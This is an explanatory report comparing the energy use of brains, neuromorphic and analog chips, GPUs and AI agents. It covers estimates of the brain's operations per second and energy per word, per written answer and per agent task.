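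Getting data in and out also takes energy. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compares simulations of a spiking network on SpiNNaker 2, a consumer GPU and ordinary processors. The GPU used 15 to 18 joules for the whole simulation, and the ordinary processors used 2.1 to 2.6. SpiNNaker 2 used clearly less energy during the simulation itself, but communicating with it took 10 to 100 times as much energy as communicating with the other machines. The researchers couldn't measure the simulation's energy separately, so they split the total in proportion to time, which assumes that the chip's power stayed constant.

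Neuroscientists who simulate real brain circuits measure energy use more strictly. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes their shared benchmark, a model of about a square millimetre of cortex with some 77,000 neurons. For the original SpiNNaker machine, they metered power at the wall socket, so that the total included the power supplies, fans and network switch, and divided the energy used by the number of spikes arriving at synapses. In one early comparison, published in 2018, SpiNNaker used about as much energy per synaptic event as an ordinary computer cluster running simulation software. The developers expect SpiNNaker 2 to be about ten times as efficient as the original.

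### A language model on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 has dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses, which makes it less flexible than SpiNNaker 2 but lets it hold more neurons. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the chip. Every weight in the model is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. The table gives the energy per token when each machine generates text for one user, with a sequence 500 tokens long.

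| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Energy per token (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication-free model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| Conventional model (400 million weights), Jetson Orin Nano | 14.3 | 0.72 |
| Conventional model (500 million weights), Jetson Orin Nano | 13.4 | 0.79 |
| Conventional model (370 million weights), H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 |
| Multiplication-free model, H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 |

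The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, with a limit of 15 watts. Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as the Jetson and was three times as fast, though it drew more power while running, about 17 watts compared with 10. The H100 used much more energy per token, but it was generating text for a single user and drew only about 125 to 135 watts. An H100 draws around 69 watts when idle, so idle power accounted for roughly half of the energy it used. Applying the 43-fold saving from batching to the conventional model's 5.5 joules per token would give about 0.13 joules, a third of Loihi 2's figure. This is only a rough estimate, because the saving was measured on much larger models.

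The H100 uses less energy per token when it can work in parallel. When the machines in the same experiment read a 16,000-token prompt instead of writing, the H100 running the multiplication-free model used 0.9 millijoules per token and Loihi 2 used 3.7.

Abreu and colleagues call their results preliminary, and a factor of two is small given the limits of the comparison. They put one of the model's repeating blocks on a single chip and estimated the speed and energy use of the full model. The conventional models on the Jetson used 16-bit numbers and would have used less energy with shorter ones. The model that ran on Loihi 2 was also weaker, averaging 39.6 on six language tests, compared with 51.1 for the 500-million-weight model.

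Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel advertised more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, over five times the H100's peak. The network used in the test processed random noise, with nine tenths of its weights removed and only a tenth of its neurons active at any time, so the chips could skip about 99 of every 100 multiplications. Intel's total appears to include the skipped ones. Counting them is a fair way to describe the work saved if a useful network can be that sparse, but a test on noise can't show whether one can.

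### How large these systems have become

Neuron counts make neuromorphic machines look closer to brains than they are. The largest SpiNNaker 2 installation, in Dresden, has about 35,000 chips. At 150,000 neurons per chip, it could simulate about 5 billion neurons, or 6% of the number in a human brain, though the software to run it at that scale is still in development.

Connections are the harder problem. A human neuron has thousands of synapses, but Hala Point has room for only about 110 per neuron. SpiNNaker 2's own memory provides about 130 bytes per neuron, which is also enough for only a hundred or so. Storing the brain's 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses would take about 800 to 8,000 Hala Points, which would draw 2 to 20 megawatts at full power.

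In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) warn engineers against copying biology too closely, because the physics of silicon differs from that of cells. They prefer to look for principles that work in any material. Results so far support them. Spikes suit axons, which can only send pulses, but the savings on a digital chip come from skipping unneeded computation and keeping memory close to the processors. NorthPole keeps memory close without using spikes.

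### Analog chips

Analog in-memory chips come closest to the machine Hinton describes. They store weights as the conductances of a grid of tiny devices. Inputs enter along the rows and sums leave along the columns, so the chip performs a whole grid of multiplications in one step.

In 2023, IBM researchers described in Nature a chip with 35 million such devices, made from a material that changes its resistance when heated. It reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, more than four times the H100's rated peak, even though it was made with an older manufacturing process. It matched the accuracy of ordinary software on a small network that recognises spoken keywords. The team also ran a larger speech-recognition network on more than 140 million devices across five chips, with accuracy close to but below that of software. This larger network has 45 million weights, and GPT-3 has almost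 4,000 times as many.

Other circuits reduce the gain. The chip must convert each column's current to a digital number before sending it to another part of the chip. In many designs the converters use more energy than the multiplications, and they use more with each additional bit of precision. The IBM chip also left some of the network's steps to digital processing elsewhere. The team had trained the network on digital computers, so the knowledge in its weights was not mortal either. Hinton's idea of an analog machine that learns using its own quirks remains untested at this scale.

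### Living neurons on a chip

Chirimuuta goes further than Hinton, arguing that evolution had to make full use of its materials, so brains must use the chemistry of living cells for much of their signalling. If she is right, engineers might have to build with living neurons to match the brain.

In 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses told the cells where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. Within five minutes of play, the cultures sustained longer rallies than the control groups, though they still played poorly.

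In 2025, Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained version, the CL1, which keeps the cells alive for up to six months. The company says a rack of 30 units uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts each. At the human brain's average power per neuron, 800,000 cells would use about 0.2 milliwatts. The pumps, heating, gas supply and electronics therefore use about 150,000 times as much power as the cells, and one unit uses more than a human brain.

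Much of that overhead would shrink per neuron in a larger culture, because one set of pumps could supply more cells. But thick tissue needs blood vessels, which the cultures lack. The experiment is also a poor test of Chirimuuta's claim, because the electrodes exchange only electrical signals with the cells, not the chemical ones she considers essential. The cells' knowledge is fully mortal, because nobody can copy a trained culture before it dies.

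### Memory, single users and learning

Olin-Ammentorp argues that neuromorphic engineers should stop focusing on the energy used per multiplication, which chip companies are already reducing quickly. He thinks the remaining advantages of brains are their memory capacity, their efficiency in serving one user, and their ability to learn while they work.

His case for memory starts from the same numbers that limit Hala Point. At 4.7 bits each, the brain's synapses could store 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 accelerators he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. NorthPole and SpiNNaker 2 hold so little because the fast memory that designers put beside arithmetic circuits uses six transistors per bit and has hardly shrunk in recent chip generations. The argument is strong for hardware but weaker for ability, because language models with less than a terabyte of weights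 can recall far more facts than any person. A system may therefore not need the brain's storage to match what a person knows.

The measurements on Loihi 2 and the H100 support his second point, since a chip that keeps its weights in place doesn't need batching to be efficient. The advantage matters in a robot, a car or a hearing aid, which has only one user. In a data centre with thousands of users, batching removes most of that advantage.

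*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop of about seventy researchers, reaches a similar view on learning. Most AI systems stop learning when their training ends, while a doctor improves with every patient. Training a network further on new material can also make it forget old material. The brain avoids this partly by changing only the synapses involved in an experience. Neuromorphic chips can do some learning themselves, and Scholze and colleagues report one small example in which SpiNNaker 2 used 31% as much energy per training step as an Nvidia RTX 4070. Nobody has yet shown that such methods work for a large language model.

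Learning during use also conflicts with batching, which requires every user to share the same weights. If a model changed its weights after each conversation, the chip would soon have to load a separate version for each user. In the GPT-3 example, that would raise the energy per token from 0.7 joules back to 8.2. Operators avoid this by keeping the weights fixed and letting the model reread earlier text, or by adding a small set of extra weights for each customer. A chip that stored its weights beside its arithmetic circuits would not have to load them, but it would need a separate set for every user.

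## Turning a brain into operations per second

Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate for the brain is 3.5 trillion operations per joule, a threshold that most accelerators in his survey fail to reach. Such a figure is easy to calculate for a chip, because its designers know how many multiplications its circuits can do each second. Researchers can measure a brain's power, but they have to decide which events in the tissue count as operations, and that decision affects the result more than any measurement does.

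*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests assuming that each neuron performs one FLOP every time it could fire. At a top rate of about 1,000 spikes a second, 86 billion neurons would then perform 86 trillion (about 10^14) FLOP/s. Counting one FLOP per synapse instead of per neuron gives 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. If we count only the spikes that reach synapses, instead of the maximum that could, this falls more than a thousandfold. *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

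Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates a FLOP/s budget large enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. No number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge, but studying it can show that some number would be enough. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The minimum could be far below either number.

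### Counting spikes at synapses

The most direct method counts one operation each time a spike arrives at a synapse. Olin-Ammentorp takes 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts:

100 trillion synapses × 0.7 spikes per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 trillion operations per joule

With 1,000 trillion synapses, the result is 35 trillion. The firing rate adds more uncertainty. Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second would lower the bottom of the range to 0.8 trillion, and Yu and colleagues' 1.2 would raise the top to 60 trillion. Both rates are for the cortex, but most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Multiplying two averages also assumes that neurons with many synapses fire as often as neurons with few.

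AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes a similar calculation to compare communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a benchmark measure of how many links a supercomputer follows each second as it searches a huge random network of points and links. Treating each synapse as a link, AI Impacts multiplied 180 trillion to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS. The record for a computer in 2014 was 23 trillion TEPS, and Japan's Fugaku has since passed 100 trillion.

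AI Impacts considered this a fairly independent check on estimates of the brain's computing. But it multiplies the same two quantities as the synaptic count, so their agreement confirms little. It is useful because it tests computers on moving data, which usually limits them more than arithmetic does. The benchmark matches the brain only roughly, because each point in its network has about 32 links, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400. The brain's links are also more local than random ones, which should make them easier to follow.

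### Modelling neurons in detail

Carlsmith relied most on a method that estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's signalling. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each of these spikes. One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total, and the rest is a margin for complications. He allowed each neuron another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to compute whether it fires. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

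He argued that learning would probably fit within this budget, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He expected other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little because they seemed slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. He also thought the arguments for a smaller budget were stronger than those for a larger one, since neurons are noisy and may be redundant.

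The choice of neuron model alone can change the total a great deal. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), the simplest spiking model takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per neuron for each millisecond of activity, or 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes a few hundred to more than a thousand FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or up to about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Researchers have also trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that using one for every neuron could take 10^21 FLOP/s.

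Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain's workings into a computer, would take 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much of the biology the computer has to copy. Participants in their workshop considered three levels of detail most plausible. Simulating spiking neurons would take an estimated 10^18 FLOP/s, adding the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron would take 10^22, and adding its chemistry would take 10^25.

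Programming choices also change how many operations it takes to simulate the same brain. Many simulations update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. For 100 trillion synapses, that is 10^18 updates per second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so at 0.7 spikes per second it makes about 14,000 times fewer updates. The saving in total arithmetic is smaller, because the neurons still need regular updates and the program has to keep track of events, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it is still several orders of magnitude.

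These higher figures measure how much arithmetic it takes to imitate neurons. They can't describe how much computing the brain does, because at 20 watts, 10^25 FLOP/s would be 5 × 10^23 operations per joule. That is more than a thousand times the number of bits an ordinary computer could erase with a joule at the limit set by physics, and each FLOP involves many bits.

### Scaling up from the retina

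Another approach, which doesn't model neurons, is to measure how much computing it takes to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale up to the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

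Moravec expected cheap machines to have this much computing power in the 2020s. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card from 2022, can perform 8 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, so his forecast was nearly right about the hardware.

Carlsmith found that the scaling factor from the retina to the whole brain could be anywhere from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Deep neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. But nobody has shown that the retina's work requires networks that large, and the retina is more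 specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

A similar estimate for vision gives a much lower number. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about a billion FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is surely too low, because the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures into a thousand categories. Any correction for that other work is a guess, and it could be large.

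Forecasters who use these methods disagree about what engineers have to copy from the brain. As the Foresight Institute explains, Moravec assumed that programmers could replace many of the brain's functions with different algorithms that need less computation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed that programmers would have to simulate the brain's neurons, and he estimated about 10^16 operations per second.

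### Two much higher estimates

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the brain at 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate that it can perform 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 watts |
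|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, rescaled by Carlsmith | Detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 | 5 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^13 |
| AI Impacts | Links followed | 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 |
| Olin-Ammentorp | Spikes arriving at synapses | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 |
| Carlsmith | Arithmetic to model neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Sharma | Range from earlier studies | 10^15 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |
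| Ma and Guo | Reading a memory based on spike timing | 6 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |

Sharma takes a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s from earlier studies and divides it by the brain's power of 20 watts. He describes the low end as a count of spikes crossing synapses. But to reach 10^15 with 100 trillion synapses, each synapse would have to carry an average of 10 spikes per second, far more than the brain's energy supply allows. With 1,000 trillion synapses the rate would be 1 per second, which is possible. The high end adds processing within each neuron's branches and slower chemical signals, so it is an estimate of the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain. Dividing it by the brain's power treats that arithmetic as if the brain performed it.

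Ma and Guo derive their figure from an estimate of the brain's memory. They assume the brain stores 7.48 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), reads all of it every 50 milliseconds, and uses three 64-bit numbers per operation. Their memory estimate is about 12,700 times Olin-Ammentorp's highest, 590 terabytes, and this accounts for nearly all of the gap. Their other two assumptions almost cancel out, because they assume the brain reads each bit far more often than Olin-Ammentorp does but needs far more bits for each operation.

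The store is so large because Ma and Guo count the patterns of spike timing that small groups of neurons could hold. They set the smallest difference in timing at the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, although the channels that produce a spike take a large fraction of a millisecond to work. Dividing a 20-millisecond window into steps that small gives each spike's timing 138 bits, while steps of 0.1 milliseconds would give fewer than 8. They also assume that the groups nest inside larger groups, four levels deep. Without the nesting, their estimate is about 900 times smaller.

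Ma and Guo also estimate the brain's computing without using memory and get between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They assume that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and count each spike as 1,000 to 10,000 operations. The whole brain couldn't sustain that rate. Replacing it with 0.7 spikes a second gives 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, almost the same as Olin-Ammentorp's range. Their claim that the brain reaches 79% of its ideal efficiency is based on the 6.24 × 10^18 figure.

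### Comparison with current chips

Synapses store only a few bits, so the closest comparison is with a chip's low-precision arithmetic. Sharma lists Nvidia's B200 at about 4 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule at 16-bit precision and 4 × 10^13 at 4-bit. The newer Rubin chip reaches about 2.5 × 10^13 at 4-bit, less than the B200, because its power draw rose more than its peak speed.

These are the manufacturer's peak figures, and they need converting before they can be compared with a count of synaptic operations. A multiply-and-add counts as two FLOPs but only one synaptic operation. The B200's figures also include multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, which doubles the total. After both corrections, the B200's peak is about 10 trillion multiply-and-adds per joule at 4 bits, which is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain of 3.5 trillion to 35 trillion.

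The brain's figure, however, includes all the energy it uses to move signals and stay alive, while a chip's peak figure leaves out most of the energy for fetching data. In the 8-bit GPT-3 example, the chip performs 250 billion operations per joule with 64 users and 21 billion with one. On the synaptic count, the brain is 14 to 140 times as efficient as the chip serving 64 users, and roughly 160 to 1,600 times as efficient as the chip serving one. Sharma, whose estimate for the brain is higher, finds an advantage of about 50 to 5,000 times over chips in real use.

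### How much the brain can store

Estimates of the brain's memory multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each one holds. The usual figure of 4.7 bits comes from a 2015 study that measured synapse sizes in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Larger synapses are generally stronger. When the same axon made two synapses on the same branch of a neuron, both had received the same signals and were nearly identical in size. From the small differences between them, the researchers estimated that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, and specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits.

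Multiplying the memory per synapse by the number of synapses gives Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 59 to 590 terabytes for the brain. A rack of 72 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, the most in his survey, would hold about 21 terabytes. It would take 3 to 28 such racks to match the brain's estimated memory.

Sharma estimates that the brain stores about 1,000 terabytes, or about one byte for each of its 1,000 trillion synapses. He also writes that a synapse has 4.7 distinguishable states, but the measured figure is 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would store only 2.2 bits, which would roughly halve a total based on 4.7 bits.

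The synapse-size method can overestimate storage because it treats every synapse as independent, though many may hold copies of the same information. It can also underestimate storage because it ignores the wiring. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, eight times as many as recording the strength of the connection. A brain doesn't need to store that address, because the fibre already leads to the right neuron, but a computer simulating the brain usually does.

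### What a simulation of the brain costs

Simulating a machine can take far more computing than doing the machine's job. A program that spent one operation on each of an H100's transistors in every clock cycle would need 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second to imitate a chip that performs about 10^15. Rating the H100 this way would overestimate it by a factor of 120,000. A person multiplying long numbers on paper manages less than one operation per second, which is far too low a measure of what a brain can do.

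Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran one of the largest brain simulations so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24.4 petaflops, or 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which happens to fall inside Carlsmith's range for the brain. But that is how fast the supercomputer did arithmetic. It would estimate what the model needs only if each second of simulated activity took a second to compute.

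The nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops, so the simulation used only 1.1% of their capacity. Moving data was the main obstacle. The average message between parts of the program was only 357 bytes, while the network needs messages of several kilobytes to work at full speed. Even the smallest configuration that could hold the model, 4,608 nodes, had about 2,650 terabytes of memory, or 45 times what 100 trillion synapses would take at 4.7 bits each. Supercomputers have improved least in memory. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that El Capitan, one of the fastest today, has about 42,000 times the processing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times its memory.

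The simulated brain also can't do anything a person would recognise as thinking. Its neurons follow the simplest spiking model, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Brain scans determined how densely its regions connect, but Feng and colleagues' program drew the individual connections and their strengths at random. The program can therefore regenerate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires instead of storing them, which helped cut memory use to 22% of the original in tests. A real brain's synapses hold what it has learned, so no program could regenerate them this way.

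The simulation is useful for comparing healthy activity with epilepsy, its first application, but the computation it requires depends mainly on how much detail the researchers chose to include. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku that modeled neurons in far more detail. It had about 10,000 times fewer neurons than the human model and 4,000 times fewer synapses, yet it ran on eight times as many nodes and performed almost a third as many operations per second.

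## Energy per word, per task and per trained mind

Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but it is easy to count the words a person speaks or the pages they write. Dividing energy by finished work therefore requires no theory of what neurons compute. The result still depends on which energy we count for the person and for the machine, and for a single written answer that choice can change it by a factor of 600.

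### Energy per spoken word

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's energy use per word from the speed of conversation. People talk at a median of about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6 joules per word. Most speech falls between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 12 to 4 joules per word.

For the machines, he used the 12 language models from his batching comparison, measured on H100 and B200 chips in the public ML.ENERGY benchmark. He doubled the energy per token to get the energy per word, assuming two tokens per word. English text usually averages closer to 1.3, so the assumption overstates the models' energy per word. The models still used less energy per word than people. He compared the two groups with a U-test, which ranks all the values together, and found that chance alone would separate them this clearly less than one time in a thousand.

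The U-test adds little, because Olin-Ammentorp derived the human values from an assumed bell curve of speaking rates and a fixed power of 20 watts, not from measurements of people. The test can show that the models fall below those values, but not that 20 watts was the right power to use.

During a conversation, the brain also sees, hears, keeps the body upright and regulates its organs. Olin-Ammentorp argues that the energy for these jobs belongs in the total because they are not optional. But the brain can't do without a heart and lungs either, and counting the body's full 100 watts gives 30 joules per word. Counting only the extra watt or so that a demanding task adds gives 0.3 joules.

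The machine's energy per word also varies, mostly with batching. In the GPT-3 example, a chip serving 64 users at once uses about 1.4 joules per word, less than a quarter of Olin-Ammentorp's figure for a speaker. When it serves one user, it uses 16 joules per word, nearly three times the speaker's figure. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a smaller effect from the ML.ENERGY benchmark, in which the energy per reply on an H100 fell by a factor of about 3.5 as the batch grew from 4 to 64.

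Many newer models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In an example from the same paper, Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote 378 tokens where its reasoning version wrote 6,780. If the reader only wants the final answer, the energy per useful word rises about eighteenfold. A person who pauses to think before speaking also uses more energy per word than a figure based on fluent conversation suggests.

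### One written answer at four boundaries

Google metered the machines behind its Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025 (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). This unusually complete measurement includes 0.14 watt-hours for the accelerators, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 for idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and 0.02 for cooling and power delivery. It leaves out training, outside networks and the user's own device.

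A person writing a comparable answer might use far more energy or slightly less, depending on the assumptions. Google did not publish the length of the median answer, so suppose it is 250 words. A quick writer who already knows the subject might take 10 minutes. At 300 words an hour, a rate sometimes given for professional authors, it would take 50 minutes. An average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which averages 1,250 watts, or 500 watts per person in a household of 2.5.

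| Energy charged to the writer | Power (W) | 10 minutes (Wh) | 50 minutes (Wh) | Multiple of Gemini's 0.24 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra power for hard thinking | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Whole brain | 20 | 3.3 | 17 | 14 to 69 |
| Whole body | 100 | 17 | 83 | 69 to 350 |
| Body and share of home electricity | 600 | 100 | 500 | 420 to 2,100 |

The 100 watts for the body is a resting figure. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025), which adds human metabolism to countries' energy use, uses a world average of 2.9 kilowatt-hours per person per day, or about 121 watts. The household figure covers only electricity and would be higher if it included heating fuel and petrol.

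The whole-brain row is probably the closest match to Google's figure, since both include the energy needed to keep the system ready between tasks. But the comparison leaves out the energy the user spends asking the question and reading the answer. If the user types for one minute and reads for another, their body uses 3.3 watt-hours, 14 times as much as Gemini. Adding that to the AI's side reduces the quick writer's whole-body disadvantage from 69 times to about 5. A 75-watt laptop running for those two minutes would use another 2.5 watt-hours.

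The household row is a way to assign responsibility for energy use, but it is little help in estimating how much energy anyone would save by using AI. A refrigerator runs whether its owner writes the page or asks Gemini to, so AI would save that energy only if there were fewer people or they consumed less.

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. At that level, a quick writer's brain would have used less than half as much energy as Gemini.

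Google's method for finding the median may explain part of the fall. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. If Google moved ordinary questions to a smaller model, the median would drop even if the larger models had not improved.

### Reasoning and agents

A short chat answer is now a poor guide to what AI uses. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same parts of the system, namely the servers plus the building's cooling and power delivery. For the standard versions of the main chatbots, five independent estimates fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Other tasks use far more:

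| Task | Estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study, so the figure's range may be too narrow. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate near the top of that range, 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 query with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens.

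An agent is a language model that plans, runs programs, reads the results and tries again. Bahi's figure for one agent task comes from *The real energy use of agentic AI* in The Climate Brink, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs. He typed 1,138 prompts into Anthropic's Claude Code, which made more than 14,000 calls to the model and processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates this used about 170 kilowatt-hours. At the rate for ordinary chat prompts, 1,138 prompts would have used 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

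About 96% of those tokens were the agent's own earlier context, which the model reads again at every step. The text Hausfather saw was 0.4% of the total. Rereading stored context takes less energy than processing new text, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, because Anthropic charges about 10% of the normal price for it. He tested values from 1% to 25%, which gives an uncertainty of about a factor of two in either direction. The sample is also one heavy user. Another programmer estimated 41 watt-hours for a typical session, compared with Hausfather's 600.

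His agent use averaged about 3 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the 2.4 his body would use at rest and about six times what his brain would use. An agent uses less energy than a person on a task if the person would take longer than the break-even time, which is the agent's energy divided by the person's power.

| Work done by the machine | Brain (20 W) | Body (100 W) | Body and home (600 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
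| Median Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Reasoning answer, 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Agent task, 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| Developer's day with agents, 2,150 Wh | 108 hours | 22 hours | 3.6 hours |

An AI agent doing a task that would take a programmer an afternoon uses less energy than the programmer's body would in that time, but more than the programmer's brain. A chatbot answering a question uses less energy than either a person's body or brain would, unless the question is trivial.

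*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how many tokens an AI needs to do the equivalent of an eight-hour working day. The author first used about 140 million, then cut the figure to about 10 million after seeing data on real agent workflows. At Hausfather's average of 53 watt-hours per million tokens, 10 million tokens would take about 530 watt-hours, which is more than the 160 the brain uses in eight hours but less than the 800 the whole body uses. The original 140 million tokens would take 7.4 kilowatt-hours, about nine times what the body uses. The fourteenfold revision suggests that neither figure is reliable yet.

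*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports direct measurements of the energy used by small agents running on local machines. The median per run ranged from 17 watt-hours for the quickest type of task to 98 for the slowest. The machine drew nearly constant power, so the energy depended almost entirely on how long the run took. In one set of tasks it drew 25 to 34 watts on average, little more than a brain does, and used a median of 79 watt-hours per attempt, which implies that a typical attempt took two to three hours.

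Many runs failed, and on average a failed run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a successful one. If half the runs fail and each failure uses as much energy as a success, each solved task takes twice the energy of a successful run. The same correction applies to people, who also abandon drafts and make mistakes.

Because some tasks use far more energy than others, multiplying a typical figure by the number of tasks also gives a misleading total. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students. In their model, the most energy-intensive tenth of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts gave a total about 3.4 times too low, partly because the median ignores the heavy requests and partly because one visible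 prompt can trigger many hidden calls. In a 2030 scenario with more agents, the same calculation would give a total about 15 times too low. They criticise a newspaper article that likened asking a chatbot 100 questions to heating a burrito, because it multiplied a median by 100.

### Studies of people and AI doing the same work

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues compared carbon emissions instead of energy in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (2024). They reported that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

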